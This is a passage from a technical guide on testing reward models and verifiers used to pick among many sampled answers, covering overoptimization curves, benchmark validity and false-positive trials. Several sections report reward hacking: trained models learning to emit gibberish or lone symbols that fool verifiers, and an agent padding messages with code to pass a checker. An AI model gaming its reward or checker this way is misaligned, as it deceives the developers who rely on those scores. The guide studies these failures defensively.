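An average can hide a failure on a minority of prompts, so the developer should also plot separate curves for different kinds of prompt. On a right-or-wrong task, many prompts cannot show whether the ranking is bad, because their answers are all correct or all wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) therefore reports selection accuracy only on prompts with both kinds of answer. It also separates out prompts where correct answers are the minority, since majority voting is most likely to fail on these.

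The best selection method can depend on problem difficulty. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) sorted mathematics problems by how many of ten attempts the generator got right. With 32 answers per problem, choosing by reward model was less accurate than majority voting on the easiest problems but more accurate on the hardest. Most answers to an easy problem agree on the correct result, so a reward model that ignores this agreement can lose more accuracy. Estimating difficulty from a separate set of answers prevents the same lucky answers from affecting both the grouping and the result.

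If several generators supply answers, their results also need separate curves, because a reward model that appears sound with one generator can fail when a developer switches to another. Gui and colleagues tested the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on the MBPP+ programming problems. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the programs, the four that the reward model scored highest were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than the average program. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average.

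If the developer tests twenty subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, one is likely to show a fall by chance. The developer should choose the main groups before looking at the results and retest any group with a surprising result on new prompts.

### Step 6: read the highest-scored bad answers

Finally, the developer reads a few dozen answers that the scorer ranked first but the judge rated poorly, and looks for shared features. Those features may be common in all answers, so the developer also reads two comparison groups. Bad answers with middling scores show whether a feature goes with a high score, and good answers with high scores show whether it is more common in the failures.

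On the programming problems, Gui and colleagues found that the top-scored wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer and three lines longer on average. They were also more likely to be valid code, define the requested function and include a description of what it does. These features would help anyone who judged a program without running it. Gui and colleagues present the results only as correlations, which do not prove that the reward models responded to these features.

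Li and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, the highest-scoring wrong answer was usually rare, meaning the generator gave it fewer than five times. They suggest that reward models misjudge rare answers because few appear in their training data. The frequencies alone do not establish this, because if a generator makes a different mistake each time, all its wrong answers are rare, whatever their scores.

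A developer can test a suspected cause by changing it. For instance, the developer can remove the descriptions from the wrong programs and score them again. If their scores fall below those of correct programs, the scorer was probably rewarding the descriptions.

### What the patterns mean

| Pattern | Likely reading | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle line rises, judge curve falls | The scorer misranks the top answers | Rate the selected answers again and check the scorer's input |
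| Both lines are flat | The generator has run out of better answers | Sample more varied answers |
| Oracle line rises, judge curve is flat | The scorer is uninformative at the top | Rate the oracle's choices again and count tied scores |
| Two judges disagree about the fall | One judge is wrong, or the scorer and a judge measure different things | Rate each quality separately |
| Random line moves | The sampling changed | Use the same settings and prompts at every N |

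Hu found a nearly flat oracle line on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The first answer was correct 47.6% of the time, and at least one of five was correct 50.7% of the time. On 88% of the questions, all five answers were the same letter. The language model that chose among the answers corrected five errors and introduced 15, so accuracy fell to 46.0%. A better scorer would have prevented this loss, but even a perfect one could have gained only three percentage points over the first answer.

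The generator's limit depends on its settings as well as its ability. A higher temperature may make answers more varied and raise the oracle line, but it can also make selection harder. When Li and colleagues raised the temperature, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily, while the oracle line stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.9. Raising the temperature along with N can therefore produce the first pattern in the table. The developer can rule out this cause by repeating the test at a fixed temperature.

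A new scorer will not necessarily close a large gap between another method and the oracle line. *Selecting or Solving?* reports that, in tests on video questions, the gap between majority voting and the oracle line did not predict how much selection would help.

### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, a developer has a model that writes short programs and a reward model that scores them without running them. The stored set contains 400 tasks with 1,024 programs each. A thorough hidden test suite is the held-out judge. The second scorer runs each program on a few simple inputs that are not in the hidden tests.

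| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's own score | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Held-out judge curve (% correct) | 60 | 68 | 71 | 66 | 58 |
| Oracle line (% correct) | 60 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 95 |
| Random line (% correct) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second scorer (% correct) | 60 | 67 | 72 | 74 | 75 |

**Step 1.** Accuracy falls by 13 percentage points between N = 16 and N = 256 (95% confidence interval: 8 to 18 points). The programs sampled first and last are equally good, so the sampling did not change. The selection gap grows from 17 points to 37. Recovery drops from 39% to −6%, so at N = 256 the reward model does slightly worse than picking at random.

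**Step 2.** The developer groups the programs by the reward model's ranking.

| Rank by score | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Bottom half | 53% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 66% |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 74% |
| Top 1% | 57% |

The ranking is informative until the top 1%, where accuracy drops by 17 points, from 74% to 57%. At N = 256, about 92% of the selected programs come from that top 1% and nearly all the rest from the band below. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.92 × 57 + 0.08 × 74, or about 58%, which matches the curve. The same drop appears in both halves of the tasks.

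**Step 3.** Selecting with the second scorer raises accuracy on the same programs to 75%, 17 points higher than with the reward model at N = 256. The reward model was therefore passing over correct programs that another scorer could find. The developer also confirms that the reward model received the full task and program in the right format.

**Step 4.** Programmers review the selected programs for 150 tasks without seeing the scores or test results. They accept 69% of those selected at N = 16 and 57% at N = 256, almost the same fall as in the hidden tests. They also review one program per task that the oracle would have chosen at N = 256, and accept 88%. The oracle line of 95% was therefore somewhat inflated, but the generator still produced many correct programs that the reward model did not select.

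**Step 5.** Half of the tasks involve reading files that may be missing or damaged. On these tasks, accuracy falls from 68% at N = 16 to 42% at N = 256, while on the other half it stays at 74%.

**Step 6.** The developer reads 60 wrong programs that the reward model ranked first on the file-reading tasks. Of these, 41 catch every error and return a default value, which looks careful but hides failures. Only 12 of 60 wrong programs with middling scores do this. When the developer removes the error handling from the 41 programs, most drop out of the top 1%.

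The best explanation is that the reward model overrates this kind of error handling, and larger samples contain more programs that benefit from the mistake. Until the developer fixes the reward model, N = 16 is the best tested setting to use with it. Switching to the second scorer would give 72% at N = 16 and 75% at N = 256, so the last three points would take 16 times as many samples.

Several findings would overturn or weaken this diagnosis. If the fall did not recur on new tasks, it was probably chance. If the task descriptions asked programs to return a default value after an error, the hidden tests and the programmers would both be applying the wrong standard, and the reward model might be right. If the second scorer's simple inputs overlapped with the hidden tests, its rising curve would no longer show that an independent scorer can find the better programs. The evidence from the ranking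 and the programmers would remain, so the reward model would still be the most likely cause, but the developer would need another scorer to show that the problem can be fixed.

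## Testing a scorer before sampling at scale

The developer in the worked diagnosis found the fault only after best-of-256 started returning worse programs. Testing the scorer by itself takes less compute. Many developers choose a scorer by its results on a public benchmark. Those results predict fairly well which reward models choose best among 16 answers. They are much weaker evidence of which choose best among 1,000, because the outcome then depends on answers too rare for most benchmarks to include.

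### Pairwise accuracy

A typical benchmark for reward models contains a better and a worse answer to each prompt. Pairwise accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%.

If each pair is a random correct answer and a random wrong answer from the developer's own generator, pairwise accuracy equals the area under the ROC curve. Together with the share of correct answers, it determines the gain from best-of-2. Benchmark answers usually come from other models, so pairwise accuracy on a benchmark is only a rough guide even to that gain.

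At larger N, the kind of mistake a verifier makes matters more than the number of mistakes. The earlier verifier gives the top score to one wrong answer in fifty. A second verifier instead gives the bottom score to one correct answer in fifty. Both otherwise rank answers perfectly, and both have a pairwise accuracy of 98%. The table shows how often a correct answer outscores every wrong one as the number of wrong answers in the test increases.

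| Wrong answers per correct one | First verifier | Second verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 94% | 98% |
| 9 | 83% | 98% |
| 99 | 14% | 98% |

A verifier that underrates some correct answers does little harm in best-of-N, because another correct answer usually wins instead. The harm is greater when a verifier gives top scores to certain wrong answers, since those win whenever they appear in the sample. If a share F of wrong answers outscores a particular correct answer, that answer beats k independently drawn wrong ones with probability (1 − F)^k. Adding wrong answers to each test item therefore makes the test more sensitive to false positives near the top of the ranking.

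### How well benchmark scores predict later results

Early evidence on whether benchmark scores predict a reward model's performance in use was mixed. According to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that reward models with different benchmark accuracy gave similar results in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training. For best-of-N, however, *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark brought larger gains on code and mathematics problems, though it tested only one generator.

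The design of the test items explains part of this disagreement. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 designs using 14 reward models and 500 MATH problems. To measure overoptimization, they first had each reward model choose among up to 1,024 answers per problem, then fitted one curve to the model's scores and another to the accuracy of its choices. The degree of overoptimization was the area between the curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve.

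They then calculated how much of the variation in overoptimization each design's scores accounted for (r²). The table shows r² for answers from two generators, a specialized mathematics model and a general-purpose model.

| Correct answers in each item | Wrong answers in each item | r², specialist | r², general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
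| One answer in three styles | One answer in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

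The first row shows the design of RewardBench's mathematics items, and the second shows RM-Bench's. In RewardBench, the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the wrong answers were much longer, so a reward model could do well by preferring short answers. Rewriting the human solutions step by step removed most of that difference in length. Adding wrong answers from several models helped further, but restyling a single answer added little variety.

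With only 14 reward models, the small differences between the last three rows mean little. Kim and colleagues also drew the benchmark items from the same problems they used to measure overoptimization, which probably inflates the correlations. They found that the designs most closely related to overoptimization were not the best predictors of PPO results. In a smaller test with nine reward models and best-of-16, their design predicted results on programming problems better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did, but the results on safety questions were too unstable to support a conclusion.

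RewardBench 2 also uses several wrong answers. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time on those prompts. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model has trained on them. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

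Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select from the same 16 answers per prompt on seven evaluations of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. A reward model's average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it selected. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics items predicted results on mathematics and code especially well, so the score on the relevant part of the benchmark is worth checking as well as the overall score.

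A correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models of widely varying quality is less useful for choosing among the best few. If the candidates' benchmark scores vary a quarter as much as the full set's, and the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation among the candidates is only about 0.40. The test also stopped at N = 16, where a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of a scorer's ranking would affect under 2% of its choices.

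The same benchmark was a poor guide to PPO performance. Of the 17 reward models tested, all the decent ones gave similar results, but performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the model being trained had different starting points. A high benchmark score is therefore better evidence that a reward model will select good answers than that it will work well as a training reward.

### Looking for rare false positives

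Suppose a pass-or-fail check rejects all 300 wrong answers a developer tests it on. If its false positive rate is F, the probability of this result is (1 − F)^300, which is 5% when F is about 1%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it cannot rule out lower ones. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of wrong answers tested.

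A 1% limit on the false positive rate is too loose for N = 1,000, because developers mostly draw that many answers when correct ones are rare. If one answer in a thousand is correct, and the check accepts it and 1% of the wrong answers, a typical sample contains about ten false positives and one correct answer. The table shows how many wrong answers the check must reject without a mistake to support lower limits.

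| Wrong answers rejected without a mistake | Highest plausible false positive rate | Accuracy of accepted answers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 99% |

These limits assume that the wrong answers are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 300 wrong answers in groups of eight provide only as much information as about 64 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to nearly 5%. Taking one wrong answer from each of 300 problems avoids this correlation.

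If a scorer gives graded scores, the developer can find the threshold that only 0.1% of wrong answers exceed, then count how many correct answers exceed it. Suppose 5% of all answers are correct. If a tenth of the correct answers exceed the threshold, 84% of the accepted answers are correct, but if only a hundredth do, 34% are. Estimating the threshold takes a lot of data, because even with 10,000 wrong answers it depends on the ten that score highest, and the true share of wrong answers above it could easily be half or nearly twice the intended 0.1%.

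A single threshold for all prompts suits rejection sampling, but best-of-N compares answers only within a prompt. The most direct test is therefore a trial run at the intended N on prompts with known answers. If a developer draws 1,000 answers to each of 300 problems, every set contains a correct answer, and the scorer selects a correct one all 300 times, then the failure rate of best-of-1,000 on such problems is probably below 1%. This result is strong evidence because the scorer had up to 999 wrong answers to choose from in each trial.

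The trial requires the scorer to rate 300,000 answers. Kim and colleagues needed over 500,000 scores per reward model for a similar test, which they considered too many for a routine benchmark. The developer can save computation by generating the answers once and reusing them for every candidate scorer. A trial at N = 100 needs a tenth as many answers, but it would not rule out a fall at N = 1,000.

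Problems with known answers can be a poor test of a scorer. The scorer's training data may have included the problems and their solutions. The problems may also be easier than the ones the system will face, and a solution can match the answer key despite faulty reasoning.

### Stress tests

A stress test gives the scorer answers designed to expose a particular fault, including kinds of answers that rarely appear in an ordinary sample. Some tests check whether the scorer rejects correct answers. In one audit described by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

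Other tests look for false positives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers that compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Three rule-based verifiers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected up to about 22% of correct answers in a difficult dataset. Language models accepted many of these correct answers, so they would look like better verifiers in an ordinary accuracy test.

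The team then wrote 13 kinds of degenerate answers to 471 problems, including a lone symbol, meaningless text and an assurance that the answer is correct. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning before a verdict often accepted these answers. One small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted 78% of one kind. xVerify, a trained verifier that gives its verdict directly, accepted at most about 1% of any kind in the main results. Larger models usually accepted fewer of these answers, but Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 17% of one kind.

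Training a verifier on labelled answers can improve its accuracy and make it easier to fool. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier this way raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. But it also accepted 35% of answers with a misleading opening, up from 22%. When this verifier supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the model being trained learned to write lone symbols and gibberish. The original verifier was also easy to fool in the stress test, but a model trained the same way with its rewards did not learn to exploit it. A failed stress test therefore shows that a verifier has a weakness, but not how often a generator will trigger it.

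A generator that is not in training rarely writes degenerate answers. If one answer in 10,000 is degenerate and the verifier accepts a third of them, about 3% of sets of 1,000 answers will contain an accepted one. The developer can estimate this risk using the acceptance rate from the stress test and the frequency of degenerate answers found by searching stored answers.

When a task has reference solutions, the developer can alter them to make test cases. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark of AI agents that use email, calendars and other apps. Their verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference sequence. They made some changes that kept the sequence valid and others that broke it, then checked that the verifier gave the right verdict each time. They warn that these tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that altered solutions may not resemble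 what agents do.

They therefore also labelled 450 agent runs by hand. The verifier agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs, compared with 72% for a language model that judged each run in a single prompt. The published rates imply that about 310 of the runs had failed and that the verifier accepted one or two of these, so its actual false positive rate could still be around 2%.

In reinforcement learning experiments, an agent got past an early version of this verifier by filling its messages with increasingly complex code, which the language model inside the verifier mistook for a valid reply. Adding a check of the message's style stopped this. However, fixing the known weaknesses can leave others. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers had retrained to reject the strings that fooled it. A new search found other strings that such judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

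### Measuring deliberately degraded verifiers

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements taken before training predict how a verifier will fail. In their task, a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and cites the features that decided it, such as the user's role. They needed a task with a true score they could calculate exactly, and here a program can work out which of the ten features mattered.

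They degraded this exact verifier in seven ways. Before training any model, they gave each degraded version explanations of known quality, including some that cited too few features and others that cited nearly all of them. They recorded how often each version preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores tended to be too high or too low. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each verifier. The model's true score before this training was 0.73.

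| Verifier | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.87 |
| Confuses related features | 3% | 0.83 |
| Checks only that the needed features are cited | 13% | 0.69 |
| Misreads 15% of citations at random | 14% | 0.66 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 21% | 0.65 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.71 |

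The verifier with the highest error rate did not do the most damage, because it gave almost every explanation the same reward and the model learned little from it. The two verifiers that ignored unnecessary citations gave scores that were too high, and the model learned to exploit them by citing most of the features. One of these two checked only whether the citations were enough, and its reward on new policies reached 0.94 as the true score fell.

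When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, the degraded verifiers failed in similar ways, but the damage varied. The verifier that checked only for sufficient citations lowered the true score by 0.22 in the main experiment and by 0.02 to 0.10 in the repeats. The measurements therefore predicted how a verifier would fail better than how much damage it would do.

These results come from reinforcement learning on one narrow task. The test explanations are still useful for best-of-N, because an explanation that cites every feature would get the highest score from a verifier that checks only whether the citations are sufficient. A developer can test for the same weakness by adding irrelevant material to good answers and checking whether their scores rise.

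### Matching the verifier to the generator and the task

A verifier's error rates depend on whose answers it checks. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 language models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge their own and other models' solutions. For each pairing of solver and verifier, they calculated the verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In a test of 144 pairings, verifier gain predicted the improvement from rejection sampling, and did so better with ten attempts per problem than with three.

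However, verifier gain can overestimate the improvement from many attempts because it pools easy and hard problems. In the earlier example based on Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier gain is 28 points, but unlimited attempts improve accuracy by only 16 points. Verifier gain is still useful for comparing pairings. A developer who has many answers per problem can reduce the overestimate by calculating the gain for each problem and averaging the results.

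Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having a model from another family check them. A verifier accepted wrong answers more often when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while solving. Phrases that suggest checking appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but only 1–2% from two older families.

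Verification helped most with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because a model that does not know the answer usually cannot recognise it either.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how problem difficulty and generator strength affect verification, using 15 models as both generators and verifiers. Verifiers recognised more correct answers on easy problems than on hard ones. They rejected fewer wrong answers when the generator was stronger, but problem difficulty had no consistent effect on rejection. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The team's examples suggest that strong models make errors within otherwise consistent arguments, while weak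 models often contradict themselves.

Such a drop can remove most of the benefit of verification. Suppose half of the answers are correct and the verifier accepts all of them. If it rejects 68% of the wrong answers, 76% of the accepted answers are correct, but if it rejects only 17%, just 55% are. Qwen3-32B comes from the same developer as the verifier, so similarity between the models may explain part of the drop. But nearly all the verifiers rejected a smaller share of the errors from stronger generators.

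A good verifier can improve a weaker generator's accuracy more than a stronger one's. On mathematics problems that models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues also found that GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when the generator was strong. In those cases, neither verifier improved results much. Using a larger verifier helped most with weak or mid-strength generators on problems of medium difficulty. The models in the study are far weaker than today's best, so developers should measure these rates again with the generator they plan to use.

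### A minimum set of checks

The following checks cover the main risks for a system that will use N = 1,000. The developer should start with the ones that need fewer resources, because they can rule out a bad scorer before the large trial.

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on the system's own generator, with one pair from each of several hundred prompts | Mistakes confined to the highest scores |
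| Stress tests with degenerate and padded answers, altered reference solutions and equivalent rewrites of correct answers | Weaknesses that nobody thought to test |
| For a pass-or-fail check, 3,000 wrong answers from different prompts | False positive rates below about 0.1% |
| Trial best-of-1,000 on 300 prompts with known answers | Failures on other kinds of prompt, and bad reasoning that reaches the right answer |
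| Blind expert review of answers chosen at N = 1 and N = 1,000 for 100 real prompts | A fall of less than about 18 percentage points, and errors the experts overlook |

If the task has no prompts with known answers, the developer can run the trial on a similar task that does, but should then have experts review more answers from the original task. The developer should also repeat the trial whenever the generator changes, even if the scorer has not, because the new model's errors may be harder to detect.

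## Building a stronger scorer, and discounting one that stays weak

A developer whose scorer fails these tests can improve the scorer or rely on it less. An improved scorer ranks the answers differently, so better ones can reach the top. Relying on the scorer less means keeping its ranking but selecting from it less aggressively, for example by limiting N with HedgeTune or early stopping. This usually takes fewer resources, but it leaves the bad answers at the top of the ranking.

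### Labelling the scorer's own choices

A scorer usually learns from ordinary answers, but best-of-N returns the ones with the highest scores. One remedy is to label the scorer's top choices by their actual quality, add them to its training data, and retrain it. This puts most of the new labels at the top of the ranking, which a random sample of answers would barely cover.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested this loop on their smaller programming task. In each round, the system drew 512 programs, the learned verifier picked its top 32, and the team ran those 32 to measure their true quality. They then refitted the verifier with the new labels included. Over ten rounds, the quality of the top-ranked program rose from 0.154 to 0.306. When they never refitted the verifier, that quality fell from 0.154 to 0.125.

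On the larger task, the simple verifier's choices reached a quality of 0.312 after 12 rounds of refitting, compared with 0.180 without refitting. The stronger verifier's choices reached 0.358 with refitting and 0.272 without. Which programs were labelled mattered more than how many. Labelling 300 of the verifier's own choices improved its selections more than labelling 3,000 random programs. Labelling the programs the verifier was least certain about, a common strategy when labels are scarce, worked barely better than random labelling.

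This advantage disappeared on real code, the MBPP programming problems, where labels on the verifier's own choices were no more useful than the same number of random labels. Retraining still raised the quality of the chosen programs from zero to 0.153. In the artificial tasks, each problem had its own verifier, but for MBPP the team trained one verifier on some problems and tested it on others. The team ruled out the explanations that the verifier was too weak to begin with and that its choices covered too narrow a range of programs. They suspect that the new labels correct scores near the top while distorting the ranking elsewhere, but they have not tested this.

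Showing Claude Haiku 4.5 a record of its own past errors as a judge raised its average error from 0.352 to 0.397. A small model trained to correct Haiku's scores using features of the code cut the error to 0.146. Neither change improved the selected programs, because Haiku's first choice was already perfect on 34 of the 40 problems.

The source of the labels also matters. One reinforcement learning experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs and refitted the reward model every 25 steps, using labels for a tenth of the recent programs. The trained model finished with a true reward of 0.397 when the labels came from running the programs, and 0.288 when they came from a language model judge. Without refitting, its true reward collapsed to 0.063. Each setup was run once.

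A developer who retrains a scorer this way needs fresh prompts and labels to measure the new curve. They also need to repeat the loop for several rounds, because once retraining lowers the scores of the known false positives, others may take their place.

### Combining several scorers

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models help reduce overoptimization. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

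Shared mistakes limit how much an ensemble can help. Suppose each of five reward models gives top scores to 1% of wrong answers, and the system uses the lowest of the five scores. If the mistakes are independent, about one wrong answer in ten billion gets a top score from all five models. If half of each model's mistakes are common to all five, 0.5% of wrong answers still get top scores, and adding a sixth model that shares those mistakes would not help. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons are likely to share faults such as a preference for long answers.

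Averaging also gives the worst scorer as much influence as the best. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 reward models and language model judges, with up to 72 billion parameters each, to select answers from Llama 3.3 70B. When they used correctness labels for every answer to weight the scorers, the system chose correct answers up to 11.2 percentage points more often than with a plain average. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

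Their system, Weaver, therefore estimates most of what it needs from how often the verifiers agree. It converts each score into an accept or reject verdict and discards verifiers that carry little information. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, which Weaver estimates from the small labelled sample. Let aᵢ be the share of correct answers that verifier i accepts, and bᵢ the share of wrong ones. If the verifiers make independent errors on answers of each kind, the covariance between the verdicts of verifiers i and j is

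π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ).

Three verifiers give three such equations, which is enough to solve for the three differences. For example, suppose half of the answers are correct and each verifier accepts half of all answers. If the covariances are 0.12 for the first and second verifiers, 0.08 for the first and third, and 0.06 for the second and third, the differences are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The verifiers must then accept 90%, 80% and 70% of correct answers, and 10%, 20% and 30% of wrong ones. (This assumes that they do better than chance.)

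Weaver then uses Bayes' rule to combine the verdicts. If the first verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is correct are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or nearly even. A majority vote would reject it.

When the independence assumption fails, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the second and third verifiers are copies of one model that accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Their verdicts always match, so the equations make both look perfect. The first verifier is the best of the three, but it appears to accept only 66% of correct answers and 34% of wrong ones. A developer should therefore choose verifiers with different training data and methods, and check the estimated weights against some labelled answers.

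With Weaver, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini. Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the Weaver team trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict the combined score. This model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

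### Verifiers that reason before judging

Some verifiers write out a check of the answer before judging it. This gives them a chance to find a specific error, but they need training to do it well, and a label that marks an answer as wrong does not show where the reasoning failed.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, get around this by using reference solutions. A model that misses a flaw in an unfamiliar proof can often find it by comparing the proof with a correct one. They run two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, on each attempted solution, and only the teacher is given the reference solution. The student writes its own check, and training moves its predictions at each step towards the teacher's. Training also rewards correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without reference solutions.

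They tested the method mainly in a loop where the verifier criticises an answer and the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. The verifier and generator were both versions of Qwen3-8B. On mathematics problems that the generator solved less than 20% of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the science questions that the generator never solved in preliminary tests, accuracy was 21.0% with the trained verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 1.5% with no verification.

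At the same acceptance rate, the answers that the trained verifier accepted were also correct three to five times as often as those the untrained verifier accepted. Training the student to copy the teacher's written checks, without practising on its own, brought no improvement. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly.

These results include the benefit of revising answers, so they overstate what the verifier would add to best-of-N. Wu and Raghunathan compared the two uses, and the trained verifier improved selection among independent answers for all three generators they tried. But they drew only about 20 answers per problem, so their results don't show whether it would still improve selection at N = 1,000. Training also requires problems with reference solutions, and they leave code and open-ended reasoning for future work. In the earlier stress tests, verifiers that reasoned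 first often accepted meaningless answers, which is another reason to test such a verifier before relying on it.

### Execution and formal proof

A developer can sometimes replace the scorer's judgement with a mechanical check. Reddy M and Karmakar write that "a proof checker cannot be flattered", and a program's output does not depend on how polished its code looks. But many tasks have no such check. For instance, nobody knows how to turn a claim that a drug target is promising into a statement that Lean could verify.

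Even a perfect check establishes only what its test or formal statement specifies. If a test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. A theorem translated into Lean may contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved. It may also use an operation that behaves unexpectedly, such as natural-number subtraction, where 2 - 3 gives 0.

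Sampling can make such mistakes much more common among accepted answers. Suppose a model translates a theorem again before each attempt to prove it. In 2% of cases, the translation is so weak that the attempt always succeeds. The other translations are faithful, but only one in a thousand attempts to prove them succeeds. About 95% of the accepted proofs will then be proofs of the wrong statement.

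It is safer to settle on the statement to be proved before sampling begins and have an expert compare it with the original question. The developer can also check that the test or statement rules out some answers known to be wrong. If the statement is still mistaken, every accepted proof will share the mistake, and sampling more proofs will not reveal it.

### Selecting less aggressively

If no better scorer is available, a system can limit how strongly it favours high scores. Best-of-N can make high-scoring answers ever more likely as N grows, but several other selection rules put a fixed limit on this increase.

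Soft best-of-N draws N answers and then picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. The probability of picking answer i, with score sᵢ, is

exp(β sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β sⱼ).

If β is zero, every answer has an equal chance of being chosen. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the four answers to the tax question, β = 5 gives the polished but wrong answer D a 54% chance and the best answer, C, a 33% chance. The chosen answer's average expert rating is then 5.4, compared with 4 for best-of-4 and 5.25 for a random choice.

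Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse this rule for scores between 0 and 1. They prove that the KL divergence from the generator is at most

ln[N / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−β))],

which never exceeds β, however many answers the system draws. They also tested the rule with a 1-billion-parameter generator and prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, using a language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, best-of-N produced more harmful answers at large N, and soft selection reduced this effect. But with that reward model, harmlessness stayed at around 0.5 under every rule. With a stronger reward model, it rose above 0.8.

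Huang and colleagues, who derived the safe range for N from the scorer's average error, propose a pessimistic form of rejection sampling. It maximises the expected score minus a penalty for changing the generator's answer probabilities. The penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, grows with the square of the change in an answer's probability. The optimal solution never returns answers that score below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its probability under the generator rises linearly with its score. The method estimates the cutoff from the sampled scores, then randomly accepts or rejects answers to match these probabilities.

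*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) gives a simpler rule. The system picks at random from the N/M highest-scoring answers, rounded up, for a fixed M. If M is 8 and the system draws 800 answers, it returns a random one of the top 100. When N is at most M, this is ordinary best-of-N. Beyond that, extra samples only make the estimate of the top 1/M of answers more precise.

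The table compares these rules on the earlier scorer that ranks 99% of answers perfectly but puts answers of quality 0.2 in its top 1%. We assume that each answer's score equals its rank and that the developer has found the best setting for each rule.

| Method | Average quality with unlimited samples |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.20 |
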